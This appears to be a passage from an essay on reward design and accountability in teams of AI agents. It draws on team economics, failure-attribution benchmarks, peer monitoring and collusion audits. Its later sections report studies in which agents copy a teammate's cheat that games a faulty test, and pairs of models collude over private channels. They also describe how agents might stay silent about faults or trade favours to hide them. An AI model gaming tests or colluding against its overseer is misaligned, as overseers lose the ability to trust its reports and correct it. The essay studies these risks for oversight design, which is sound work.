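These figures are for a single suspect. An overseer who tests all ten agents in the pool has ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the overseer needs a stricter test, which raises the number of runs from 80 to about 135 and the number of scores from 33 to about 55.

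The way a team's result depends on its members' results matters even more. Jha and colleagues' teams succeed if at least one agent finds the answer. With the same error rates and independent errors, a team of five sound agents would fail about once in 3.2 million runs, and a team with one defective member about once in 530,000. Nobody would find the defective agent from failures this rare, though it would also do the team little harm.

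Rotation also requires some agents without the defect, for comparison. If all ten agents are copies of one model and the defect is in their shared weights, every team has it, so changing the members won't reveal it. Rotation can still expose a defect in one agent's instructions, tools or accumulated context, as long as these stay with the agent when it changes teams.

Even when the overseer has correctly identified D as the defective member, D may not have caused the latest failure. In 57% of the team's failures, D is the only agent that errs. In another 13%, D and at least one teammate err, so correcting D's work alone would not have prevented the failure. In the remaining 30%, D makes no error.

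### Clearing a member without naming the culprit

A pay scheme can work without identifying the culprit. In *Mediated Partnerships*, Rahman and Obara (2010) studied teams that divide everything they earn, as in Holmstrom's theorem. They found that such a team can give its members the right incentives if, whenever someone could profit by deviating from the plan, the evidence can statistically clear at least one other member.

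Clearing one member matters because such a team can fine someone only by paying the money to someone else, who might be the culprit. Miller's scheme already avoided this problem. Once A's report cleared B, the team could safely pay the money to B, even though nobody knew which of the others had idled.

Obara and Rahman (2006), in *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, an earlier working paper, state the condition precisely. Let *a* be the instructions given to the members and *s* what the team later observes, such as its output or a member's report. For each member *i* and each way of disobeying, calculate how much the disobedience changes the probability of every observation:

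Pr(*s* | everyone obeys *a*) − Pr(*s* | only *i* disobeys)

The condition fails if every member can disobey in a way that produces the same pattern of changes, up to scale, across all instructions and observations, so that any of them could be the culprit. If no such pattern exists, any team can come as close as it likes to any plan of action by using payments between members that add up to zero.

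The pattern has to match across all instructions, so varying the instructions makes it easier to clear someone. Obara and Rahman imagine a mediator, a disinterested person or machine that gives each member confidential instructions. In their "secret principal" scheme, the mediator usually tells everyone to work, and no money changes hands. Occasionally it secretly tells one randomly chosen member to idle. If the team succeeds anyway, that member pays each of the others a bonus.

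Suppose careful work costs an agent 1 and careless work raises its error rate from 5% to 30%. In one run in ten, the mediator secretly tells one of the five agents to be careless. If that run succeeds, the chosen agent pays each of the others 84. An agent that hasn't received the instruction sees an 8% chance that a teammate has. In that case, being careless too would lower the chance of success from 57% to 42%. Carelessness therefore reduces the agent's expected payment by 0.08 × 0.15 × 84, or just over 1, which is slightly more than careful work costs.

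The secretly careless member also has a reason to obey, because working carefully would make success, and therefore the payment, more likely. For the same reason, its disobedience can't explain a failure, so the evidence clears it and it can safely keep the bonuses that the others miss.

The scheme makes the team slightly worse in one run in ten. Using it in one run in a hundred would reduce this loss but require payments of about 840, and such rare, large payments would be a very noisy reward signal for learning agents. The scheme also relies on members not telling each other their instructions, and Obara and Rahman set collusion aside in their formal analysis. Their broader idea is easier to apply. An overseer can learn more from the same results by changing what the members do or who works with whom. If the clinic's team fails as often without A as with A, A is probably not the problem,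 even if the overseer doesn't know who is.

### Finding the fault in the logs

Economic models of teams usually assume that effort leaves no record, but AI agents leave logs of their messages, code and tool calls. A person can read a short log, but in a long one an early mistake may pass through many agents before anything visibly goes wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent teams, describes how a made-up fact or misrouted message can start a chain of failures that obscures the original error. Researchers have therefore started to use language models to trace failures to their source, a task called failure attribution.

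*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this line of work with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 agent teams. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, each for a particular question, and the remaining logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five specialists. In each log, human experts marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and having the run continue correctly from there, would have made the attempt succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts.

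Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log: giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

Two later methods give the model more help. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) work backwards from the final result through handovers and repeated details, such as numbers, to select the steps that the model should examine together. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how errors spread and where agents get stuck in loops, then have a model judge which of up to four candidate corrections would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated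 Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead asked newer models directly.

Other benchmarks are harder or more complete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 failures, with the inputs each agent received and software for rerunning the teams. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 long runs in which the decisive mistake came a median of 48 steps before the end.

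| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best scores in 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When, algorithm-built teams | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Claude Opus 5, asked directly, Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 35.7% |
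| TraceElephant | Reruns to check suspected steps, Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The scores are not fully comparable. Luo and colleagues told the model the correct answer to the team's task, as did Chen and colleagues in the result shown, but Liao and colleagues did not. Opus 5's scores are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, in which each log would count for 3.6 points. Still, performance on Who&When has clearly improved a lot, and recent methods usually find the right agent. Finding the exact step is much harder, especially in long runs. In Luo and colleagues' best result on LongRCA Bench, the predicted step was within five steps of the labelled mistake only 36% of the time.

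The log's contents matter as much as the method. When Chen and colleagues withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the team, one method's score for finding the right step fell from 30% to 17%, and its score for finding the right agent from 66% to 54%. In the clinic example, a log of outputs alone may show C converting the times wrongly but not the instructions C received, so C looks responsible for B's mistake. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When logs, which contain only outputs, don't have enough information for a reliable answer.

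An attributing model can give a wrong answer even when its internal activations contain the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activations of small open models as they read the logs. For one model with 7 billion parameters, a probe picked out the right step in 47.6% of the logs from algorithm-built teams, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because only they learned from labelled failures. But it suggests that better ways of using existing models could improve attribution.

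### Whether a failure has one culprit

All these accuracies are measured against human labels, which are less certain than the percentages suggest. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. They often found mistakes by several agents in one log and had to decide which was most serious. Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement can be subjective.

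Different rules can also produce different culprits from the same log. Suppose E makes up a fact and D, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When rule, E is responsible, because E made the first mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would name D, because the team could still recover until D missed the error. If blame means causing a failure by breaking a duty, both agents are to blame, and a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark a correct answer wrong.

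*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested how far experts agree when they aren't asked to settle on one culprit. Three experts independently examined 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

The researchers attribute this to different but reasonable views of how the team should have worked. One expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. That is probably part of the explanation, but experts also disagree when some of them overlook a mistake in a long log. Labellers agree more when they have to pick one step. In Chen and colleagues' first round, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So experts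 may often agree on the main culprit but disagree about who else contributed.

According to In and colleagues, the poor results on earlier benchmarks come from forcing a single answer, not from weak models. They had models analyse each log several times, ranked the steps by how often the models marked them, and compared the result with the experts' ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for Magentic-One and 0.79 for algorithm-built teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. These results show that models can produce useful lists of suspect steps, but they don't show that the single-answer rule explains most of the earlier failures, since newer models and methods have greatly improved scores on Who&When under the same rule.

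Some newer work allows for several culprits. *ASCon* (2026) defines the correct answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) also allow several culprits, but exclude agents that only did what a faulty teammate told them to do, unless their own actions contributed. Under these instructions, C would not be blamed in the reminder example. Yang and colleagues point out that a training rule that treats every step after the first error as wrong would punish agents that tried to repair the damage.

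Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm. Suppose each of the five modules takes one second to respond, as its specification allows, but the clinic's web page times out after four and a half seconds. Any agent could have prevented the failure by writing faster code, so all five caused it, but none broke a duty. The person who wrote the specifications may be to blame, or perhaps nobody is. A method that must always name an agent will get such cases wrong. In Du and Chen's tests on genuine accidents, language models used as judges always named someone, whereas their own system blamed nobody.

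### Pooling removes scores, not logs

The clinic's overseer can still read these logs of the agents' messages and code when the reward is pooled, but it no longer needs to score each agent separately. Individual rewards require those scores, so training with them produces a record of each agent's performance. In the earlier example, 33 runs of this record would be enough to expose a defective member. With a pooled reward, whether divided or copied, training needs only one number per run, and a designer may have chosen pooling to avoid the work of producing more.

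The overseer then has to recover the missing information from the logs. Even an unreliable attribution method can help if the overseer combines its results over many failures. Suppose D has the 30% error rate and a method correctly identifies the agent that made the first mistake two-thirds of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other agents. It would attribute about 45% of failures to D and about 14% to each of the others. After 47 runs, roughly 20 of them failures, it would have attributed about nine failures to D and about three to each teammate. This works even if the same five agents always work together, in which case team results alone could not identify D.

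This calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are evenly spread. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the type of agent and the position of the step. If a method tends to blame whichever agent writes the final code, repeating it hundreds of times will only make the overseer more confident in the wrong answer. An agent that deliberately hides its mistakes could also bias the method.

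Separate scores have the opposite weakness. They show where a fault appears but not where it came from. If C's module fails its tests because B described the calendar wrongly, C loses the points. To trace the fault to B, an investigator would need logs showing that C's instructions came from B.

An overseer can keep the shared reward and still get both kinds of evidence by scoring each member's work in a sample of runs and leaving those scores out of training. Agents would then have less reason to exploit the scores than Wang and colleagues' football players had to exploit their individual rewards. That advantage shrinks if the overseer uses the scores to decide which agents to keep, because it would then be more likely to keep agents that happen to score well without doing good work.

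## When teammates watch each other

Teammates, as well as the overseer, can look for a defective member. Agent B has to call D's code to make its own module work, so it may run into a fault that an outsider would need hours to find in the logs. Pooling rewards also gives B a reason to act on it. If D idles and output falls by 10, B loses nothing under individual rewards, 2 under an equal division and 10 under a copied reward. So pooling might improve accountability by giving every member a stake in the others' work, even though it can deprive the overseer of separate scores.

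### Who does the watching

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) mostly gave the job of watching teammates to a specialist. In their example, two people lift heavy cargo into a truck, and the total weight they load in a day doesn't show how much each of them lifted. Someone has to watch them, but that person might slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor hire and dismiss workers and keep whatever is left after paying their wages.

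Suppose a monitor pays each of the clinic's five agents 5 and keeps the other 25. If E idles and still gets its wage, the monitor loses 10, so spending 3 to watch E is worthwhile. Under an equal division, each teammate would lose only 2 if E idled, so none would spend 3 to watch it, although the four of them together would lose 8.

But the monitor has to be able to tell work from idleness. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) cites Alchian and Demsetz for the point that outsiders don't know what happens inside a team. Alchian and Demsetz expected more profit sharing in small teams of professionals such as lawyers, whose work is hard to judge by watching.

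Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, studied whether colleagues could keep each other working. In all but the smallest firms, free riding seems to cancel the motivating effect of a profit share, so they added peer pressure to their model. This pressure includes guilt, which works even when nobody is looking, and shame, which depends on others seeing what a member did. In the clinic's team under an equal division, an agent loses 4 by working and gains 2. If working also let the agent avoid displeasure worth 2, that would be enough to motivate it.

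But some teammate has to apply the pressure, and the others can free ride on whoever does. Suppose A can get E back to work by confronting it, at a loss of 3 to itself. Under an equal division, A gains only 2 from E's work, so it does nothing. Under a copied reward, A gains 10, but it would do even better if B, C or D confronted E first. Suppose the four decide independently, and each acts just often enough to leave the others indifferent between confronting E and waiting. Then about 20% of the time, nobody confronts E. In a team of a hundred, the figure is about 30%.

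People partly get around this because some will punish shirkers even when doing so leaves them worse off. Carpenter supports this explanation with an experiment using a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. He argues that such punishment doesn't require a small group. Language models may have learned to do the same from human writing, but a designer would have to test for it.

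Another solution is to put one member in charge. Li and Schnedler analyse a project that needs work from at least two people. The employer sees only whether the project succeeded and refuses to blame anyone who might be innocent. If the employer makes the whole team responsible and the project fails, the employer cannot tell who should have taken the lead and so blames nobody. Members who foresee this have no reason to take the lead. Naming one responsible member solves the problem, but only if the employer cannot blame anyone else.

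This argument applies to an overseer who has to decide which agent to replace. If the overseer is reluctant to remove a sound agent, threatening to replace all five will not make any of them check the others. The argument doesn't apply to a copied reward, which falls for every member after a failure, including those not at fault.

### Joint pay when the same agents meet again

In these examples, confronting a colleague is a separate burden. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studies agents that work together repeatedly and can punish a colleague's idleness simply by idling themselves. Joint pay makes this punishment effective, and the punishment can in turn make joint pay the cheapest scheme.

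Two members of the clinic's team, A and B, do a long series of similar jobs. Careful work costs an agent *c* = 4 and succeeds with probability *q<sub>H</sub>* = 0.8. Careless work costs nothing and succeeds with probability *q<sub>L</sub>* = 0.4. The agents see each other's effort, but the employer sees only who succeeded. The employer can pay bonuses but not impose fines.

With individual pay, careful work raises an agent's chance of a bonus by 0.4, so the bonus must be at least 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10. The employer then pays each agent 8 per job on average. If the employer pays only when both agents succeed, and they work together just once, the bonus has to be 12.5 because they earn it less often. The average payment is still 8.

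Repetition changes this. Suppose each agent works carefully until the other is careless, and from then on is careless itself. Let β be the bonus when both succeed, and let δ be the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next job relative to the current one. Careful work is an equilibrium if

(*q<sub>H</sub>*²β − *c*) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ *q<sub>H</sub>q<sub>L</sub>*β + δ*q<sub>L</sub>*²β ÷ (1 − δ)

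The left side is the value of both agents working carefully on every job. The right side is what A gets by being careless once while B is careful, after which both are careless on every job. Kvaløy and Olsen (2005), in *Team Incentives in Relational Employment Contracts*, give the smallest bonus that satisfies the condition:

β = *c* ÷ [(*q<sub>H</sub>* + δ*q<sub>L</sub>*)(*q<sub>H</sub>* − *q<sub>L</sub>*)]

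With δ = 0.5, the bonus is 10. If both agents work carefully, each earns 6.4 − 4 = 2.4 per job, and the whole series is worth 4.8. If A is careless, it earns 3.2 once and then 1.6 per job, which is also worth 4.8. The threat is credible because A's best reply to a careless B is to be careless too, which earns it 1.6 per job, while working carefully would lose it 0.8.

| Pay scheme | Bonus | Average payment per agent and job |
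|---|---|---|
| Individual, for own success | 10 | 8 |
| Joint, agents meet once | 12.5 | 8 |
| Joint, agents meet repeatedly, δ = 0.5 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Joint, agents meet repeatedly, δ = 0.9 | 8.6 | 5.5 |

Repetition doesn't reduce the cost of individual pay, because B's carelessness doesn't affect A's bonus. The employer in this example therefore pays less by pooling rewards, even though it could measure each agent separately. In a team of five that earns a bonus only when all succeed, the average payment at δ = 0.5 falls to about 5.4, because having four teammates turn careless is a heavier punishment than having one do so.

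A finite series can be enough. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover) showed that repeating a task can replace part of the explicit reward, and *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) gives an example with only two jobs. Effort costs each manager 1. A job succeeds 30% of the time if neither manager works, 40% if one does and 80% if both do. On the second job, a bonus of 2.5 makes both working an equilibrium, but both idling is an equilibrium too. The threat of both idling on the second job lets the employer pay a bonus of only 2 on the first. A manager that idles on the first job gains 0.2 there, but loses 0.25 on the second if its colleague retaliates and both idle.

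Repeated contact can also help agents collude. Suppose a job succeeds 70% of the time, instead of 40%, when only one manager works, so a second worker adds little. Over a long series of jobs, patient managers would rather take turns working than both work every time. Glover's formula shows that preventing this takes a bonus of about 5, compared with 2 in the original case. B and C, who would find the same bugs in A's module, are in a similar position. Shared luck also weakens the case for joint pay, because a good specification may make both agents succeed whether or not they worked. Paying agents for doing better than each other removes the effect of this luck, and can be cheaper when luck matters a lot or the agents are impatient.

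The agents also have to see each other's effort, not just the results. In the example, a careful agent still fails 20% of the time. If every failure triggered the punishment, two careful agents would reach their first failure after fewer than three jobs on average, and their cooperation would collapse even though both had been careful.

Keeping rewards small matters less for AI teams than for an employer, because a designer who copies a numerical reward to every agent saves nothing by making it smaller. The more relevant result is that the prospect of retaliation can make up for a weak reward. That prospect has little effect on an agent whose memory ends with the session. Its δ is in effect zero, so joint pay loses its advantage. Training that scores each session separately has a similar limitation. If D is careless in one session and its teammates retaliate in the next, the update to D's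 earlier behaviour doesn't include the loss.

### Borrowers who no longer guaranteed each other

Group lending allows a fairly direct test with people who meet repeatedly. Many lenders to the poor have made each borrower guarantee the loans of others in a group, hoping that members will choose reliable partners and press each other to repay. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) tested this with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. The bank lent to women with small businesses, who joined groups of five within a larger lending centre. If one member defaulted, the other four were liable for the debt first, followed by the rest of the centre.

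In the first trial, the bank converted 80 of 169 centres, chosen at random, to individual liability between August 2004 and May 2005. The borrowers still met every week and made their payments together, but their group savings moved into individual accounts. Researchers often saw groups clap at the news. In the second trial, the bank randomly assigned 124 villages in new areas to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. It eventually opened centres in 68 of the villages.

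Neither trial found a significant change in default. The table shows the share of loans with money still owed 30 days after the final due date, and the estimated effect of individual liability on that share.

| Borrowers | Average across the sample | Change with individual liability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing members of the original centres | 3.1% | +1.1 points | 1.1 |
| New members of the original centres | 12.9% | +2.5 points | 1.8 |
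| Members in new areas | 6.8% | −1.8 points | 1.4 |

Giné and Karlan describe the lack of an effect in the original centres as accurately estimated. Their results support this more clearly for the amount of money overdue than for the number of borrowers in arrears. Among existing members, the overdue share of the debt averaged 0.1% and barely changed. But the share of loans that were overdue could plausibly have fallen by about 1 percentage point or risen by as much as about 3. A 3-point rise would double the rate.

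Joint liability seemed to make members pay more attention to each other. When researchers asked new members how many times others had defaulted, their answers were off by about 0.65 on average, and individual liability increased the error by 0.26. The extra attention apparently did little to improve repayment, except among borrowers with weak ties to their centre. Those who switched to individual liability had more repayment problems than similar borrowers who stayed under joint liability.

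Joint liability also had drawbacks. Centres that converted to individual liability had almost three more active accounts than the others, where the average was about 15. According to J-PAL, a network that promotes randomised trials, individual liability made existing centres 37% less likely to dissolve. Bank officers in new areas were still reluctant to open centres without guarantors.

A shared penalty can cause defaults, because a borrower who could repay her own loan may give up if she can't also cover her group's debts. Giné and Karlan discuss a separate study of borrowers whom a Muslim organisation had told to default. In 80% of credit groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, but this was true of only 20% of neighbourhoods. An all-or-nothing team reward can discourage agents in the same way.

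The weekly meetings probably explain much of the main result. Borrowers could still see who paid, and they might later need informal loans from the same neighbours. Giné and Karlan removed the shared penalty but kept most of what let members observe each other. Their trials therefore suggest that visibility and long acquaintance can sustain good conduct without a pooled reward, but they don't show what joint liability would do among borrowers who never met.

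### AI teammates that copy a cheat

Among AI agents, visibility can have the opposite effect, because an agent that sees a teammate's misconduct may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out when this happens. The agents received programming problems with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test in a forbidden way.

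Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission. Only 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat that the check had accepted.

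| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

These figures come from several experiments with somewhat different conditions, so only the large differences are informative. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as a kind of permission. Changing the label on the same code changed how many agents copied it, and agents' written reasoning often mentioned the acceptance. In the first round, before any teammate had cheated, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible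 tests. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't read it and had an empty record.

Many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected, so permission doesn't fully explain the copying. They could also see in the record a method that passed a test that no honest solution could pass. It therefore isn't enough for an overseer to catch a cheat if other agents can still read the code.

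The cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on the new problem if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Alignment training may explain the difference, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A designer can't assume that a model will correct its teammates just because other models from the same company do.

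Warnings from honest agents considerably reduced the spread of cheating, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, the record showed six teammates, one of them a cheater, without labels. Of 80 agents, 61 cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning in the team chat, and 2 with two warnings. In another comparison, a chat message reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents, but a note in the record beside an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

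Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. By the fourth round after the cheat appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

These honest agents were built into the experiment, and Vaid had a model write their warnings from a fixed prompt. The results show that warnings can work, but not how often agents would volunteer them. More importantly for the case for pooling, all the agents had fixed weights and none received a pooled reward. A teammate's cheating did not reduce their reward, and they earned nothing for correcting it, so the experiments show the effects of visibility but don't test pooling.

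### What mutual monitoring needs

Members who can see more of their teammates' work can find faults in it more easily, but Vaid's results suggest that they can also copy cheats more easily. One way to limit this copying is to label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid proposes, and to let teammates' warnings circulate before work is accepted.

A member that sees a fault must be able to act on it. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to stop it. Vaid suggests letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. Avalon-M1's agents have stronger means, including punishment and peer review. In Che and Yoo's model, a member can respond by stopping work, but in a larger team this hurts the innocent members along with the guilty one. It also works only if the same agents will meet again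 and remember what happened. A team that exists for a single session needs a sanction that takes effect during that session.

A pooled reward gives members a reason to care about a fault only if the fault lowers the reward. Suppose B gives up 1 point to check D's module, and the check has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault, which D can then repair. If D doesn't repair the fault, the overseer's tests catch it with probability *t* and the team loses 10 points. Under a copied reward, checking gains B an average of 0.3 × *t* × 10 = 3*t* points, so it is worthwhile only if *t* is above one third. Under an equal division, B gains only a fifth of that, 0.6*t*, which is always less than 1 point, so checking is never worthwhile.

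No test covers the fault that loses one booking in a thousand, so its *t* is zero. B then has no reason to look for it under either scheme, however much of D's work B can see. If the overseer ran a hidden test for lost bookings on one project in ten, a copied reward still wouldn't give B enough reason to check. The overseer would have to run the test on more than a third of projects, or keep testing one in ten and deduct more than 33 points for each fault found.

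## Collusion against an overseer

More frequent testing gives B a reason to look for faults in D's module, but B still has to decide what to do after finding one. If there is no time for a repair, B can only keep quiet or tell the overseer, and under a copied reward B loses 10 points by telling. People who worry that a team of agents will collude often have this kind of silence in mind, perhaps in return for a favour from D.

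### What counts as collusion

Collusion is coordinated behaviour by some agents that serves them against the purpose set by the overseer or designer. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, turn a similar idea into a measurement. Let *F* be the objective that the designer wants the whole team to maximise. Let *x*<sub>0</sub> be the choices the team makes when it runs normally, and *x<sub>S</sub>* the choices it makes when a group *S* of two or more agents deviates. The group is collusive to degree Δ if

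*F*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) − *F*(*x<sub>S</sub>*) ≥ Δ

Suppose the booking program is worth 50 to the clinic when the team runs normally, but only 42 when B and D agree to leave the fault in. Their agreement reduces the program's value to the clinic by 8. The test score is still 50, so an auditor who used it as *F* would find no collusion.

A private agreement that doesn't harm the clinic is ordinary cooperation. For example, B and C might agree on who reviews which module. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), which evaluates monitors that read models' internal activations, includes several cases that resemble collusion but aren't: agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel, agents that are instructed to collude and refuse, and agents that openly state a preference. A monitor that flags these agents may only be detecting privacy or talk about collusion.

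Price-fixing is different because sellers are supposed to compete, so an agreement on prices is itself the offence. The clinic's agents are supposed to coordinate, so an overseer must know who benefits from their coordination to tell whether it is collusion.

Copies of one model can also do the same damage without colluding. If all five agents assume that the clinic's calendar uses local time, nobody reports the error, and the clinic loses as much as if they had agreed to hide it. The inequality above can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only the loss. Nakamura and colleagues' verbal definition also requires the agents to coordinate. An overseer could look for coordination by changing an agent's teammates. An agent that misses an error will probably miss it whoever its teammates are, while one that keeps quiet as part of a deal should report it once the deal is gone.

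Silence under a shared reward is a borderline case of collusion. An agent may stay silent because reporting a problem would lower its own reward, whatever the other agents do. It has not communicated with them or agreed to stay silent, but the overseer is as badly informed as if it had.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues audited nineteen language models, citing the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as a reason for concern. In one setting, each agent claims a software task. The team earns a higher score for claiming more tasks and higher-priority ones. It loses points for each agent's cost of doing its task and whenever two agents claim the same task.

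The control teams had only a public channel. In the "unprompted" teams, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others. In the "prompted" teams, the pair also had instructions to act as a secret coalition and maximise their own joint reward.

Nakamura and colleagues measured actions and messages separately. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's own, so it is high when the pair has taken the tasks that suit it and left the others with poor ones. Another language model scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

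| Change from the control teams | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message scores rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven of nineteen is about what coin tosses would produce. Averaged over all the models, the private channel alone raised the pair's advantage by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so it may have had no effect on the advantage. The message score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), so the channel changed what the agents wrote more reliably than what they did.

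Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then often choose actions that don't benefit them. Some prompted agents seem to have been bad at colluding rather than unwilling. Pairs running Kimi K2 gained no significant advantage even when they chose their tasks before everyone else and better ones were available.

The rise in the unprompted message scores is also weak evidence of bad intent. On one version of the judge's scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one example from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent tells its partner which task it's taking and suggests another that would suit the partner, so that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague might. The evidence is somewhat stronger for GPT-4.1-mini, whose pairs gained an advantage of 2.18 over 50 repetitions (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But Nakamura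 and colleagues chose this model for the longer test because it had already stood out.

In teams of GPT-5.4-mini agents prompted to collude, a monitor that read the private channel and publicly posted whatever it flagged cut the pair's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. However, the monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, so it would also have flagged B and C's harmless arrangement about reviews.

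The audit is less informative about pooled rewards, because it checks for a pair that does well at its teammates' expense. If all five of the clinic's agents hide D's fault, there are no other teammates to compare them with. The monitors in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* also deal with teams that have at least one honest member, but a copied reward could produce a team with none.

### How a supervisor is bought

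Economists usually study a simpler form of collusion, in which a worker pays an inspector to say nothing. The standard model comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986). In the model, a principal employs an agent to do work and a supervisor to watch the agent. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, but the supervisor sees some evidence of it and reports to the principal.

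In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal learns only that the parts have arrived. If the engineer and the worker can't make private deals, the principal can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay for every faulty part the engineer reports.

The engineer is easy to bribe because the wage is fixed. An unfavorable report costs the worker money and earns the engineer nothing, so both do better if the worker gives the engineer part of the saving in return for a clean report. In this extreme case, the principal gets no information, however much it pays, and might as well not hire an engineer.

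The same arithmetic works for the clinic. Suppose B inspects D's module for a fixed reward of 5, and D loses 10 if B reports the fault. D gains by offering anything up to 10 for B's silence, and B gains by accepting even 1. To prevent every such deal, the overseer has to ensure that

B's reward for reporting ≥ B's reward for silence + the most that D would pay

which here means at least 15 for a report. Honesty has to pay at least as much as silence would bring, including the bribe. The overseer could instead reduce D's penalty. If a report cost D only 3, then 8 would be enough for B, but D would have less reason to be careful in the first place. Tirole concludes that the risk of such deals limits the incentives an organisation can use.

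Agents usually offer each other private favours rather than money, and favours can be inefficient. If D gives up 2 points' worth of its own time for every point's worth of help to B, it can offer B at most 5 points' worth, so an honest report needs to earn B only 10 points.

Supervisors can still be useful in some cases. If the principal later sees a result that depends on the quality of the parts, it can tie the engineer's pay to that result. Collusion costs the principal nothing if the supervisor is risk neutral and bears the whole gain or loss from the work, because letting the worker slack would then reduce the supervisor's own income. This supervisor is close to Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, who keeps whatever is left after paying wages.

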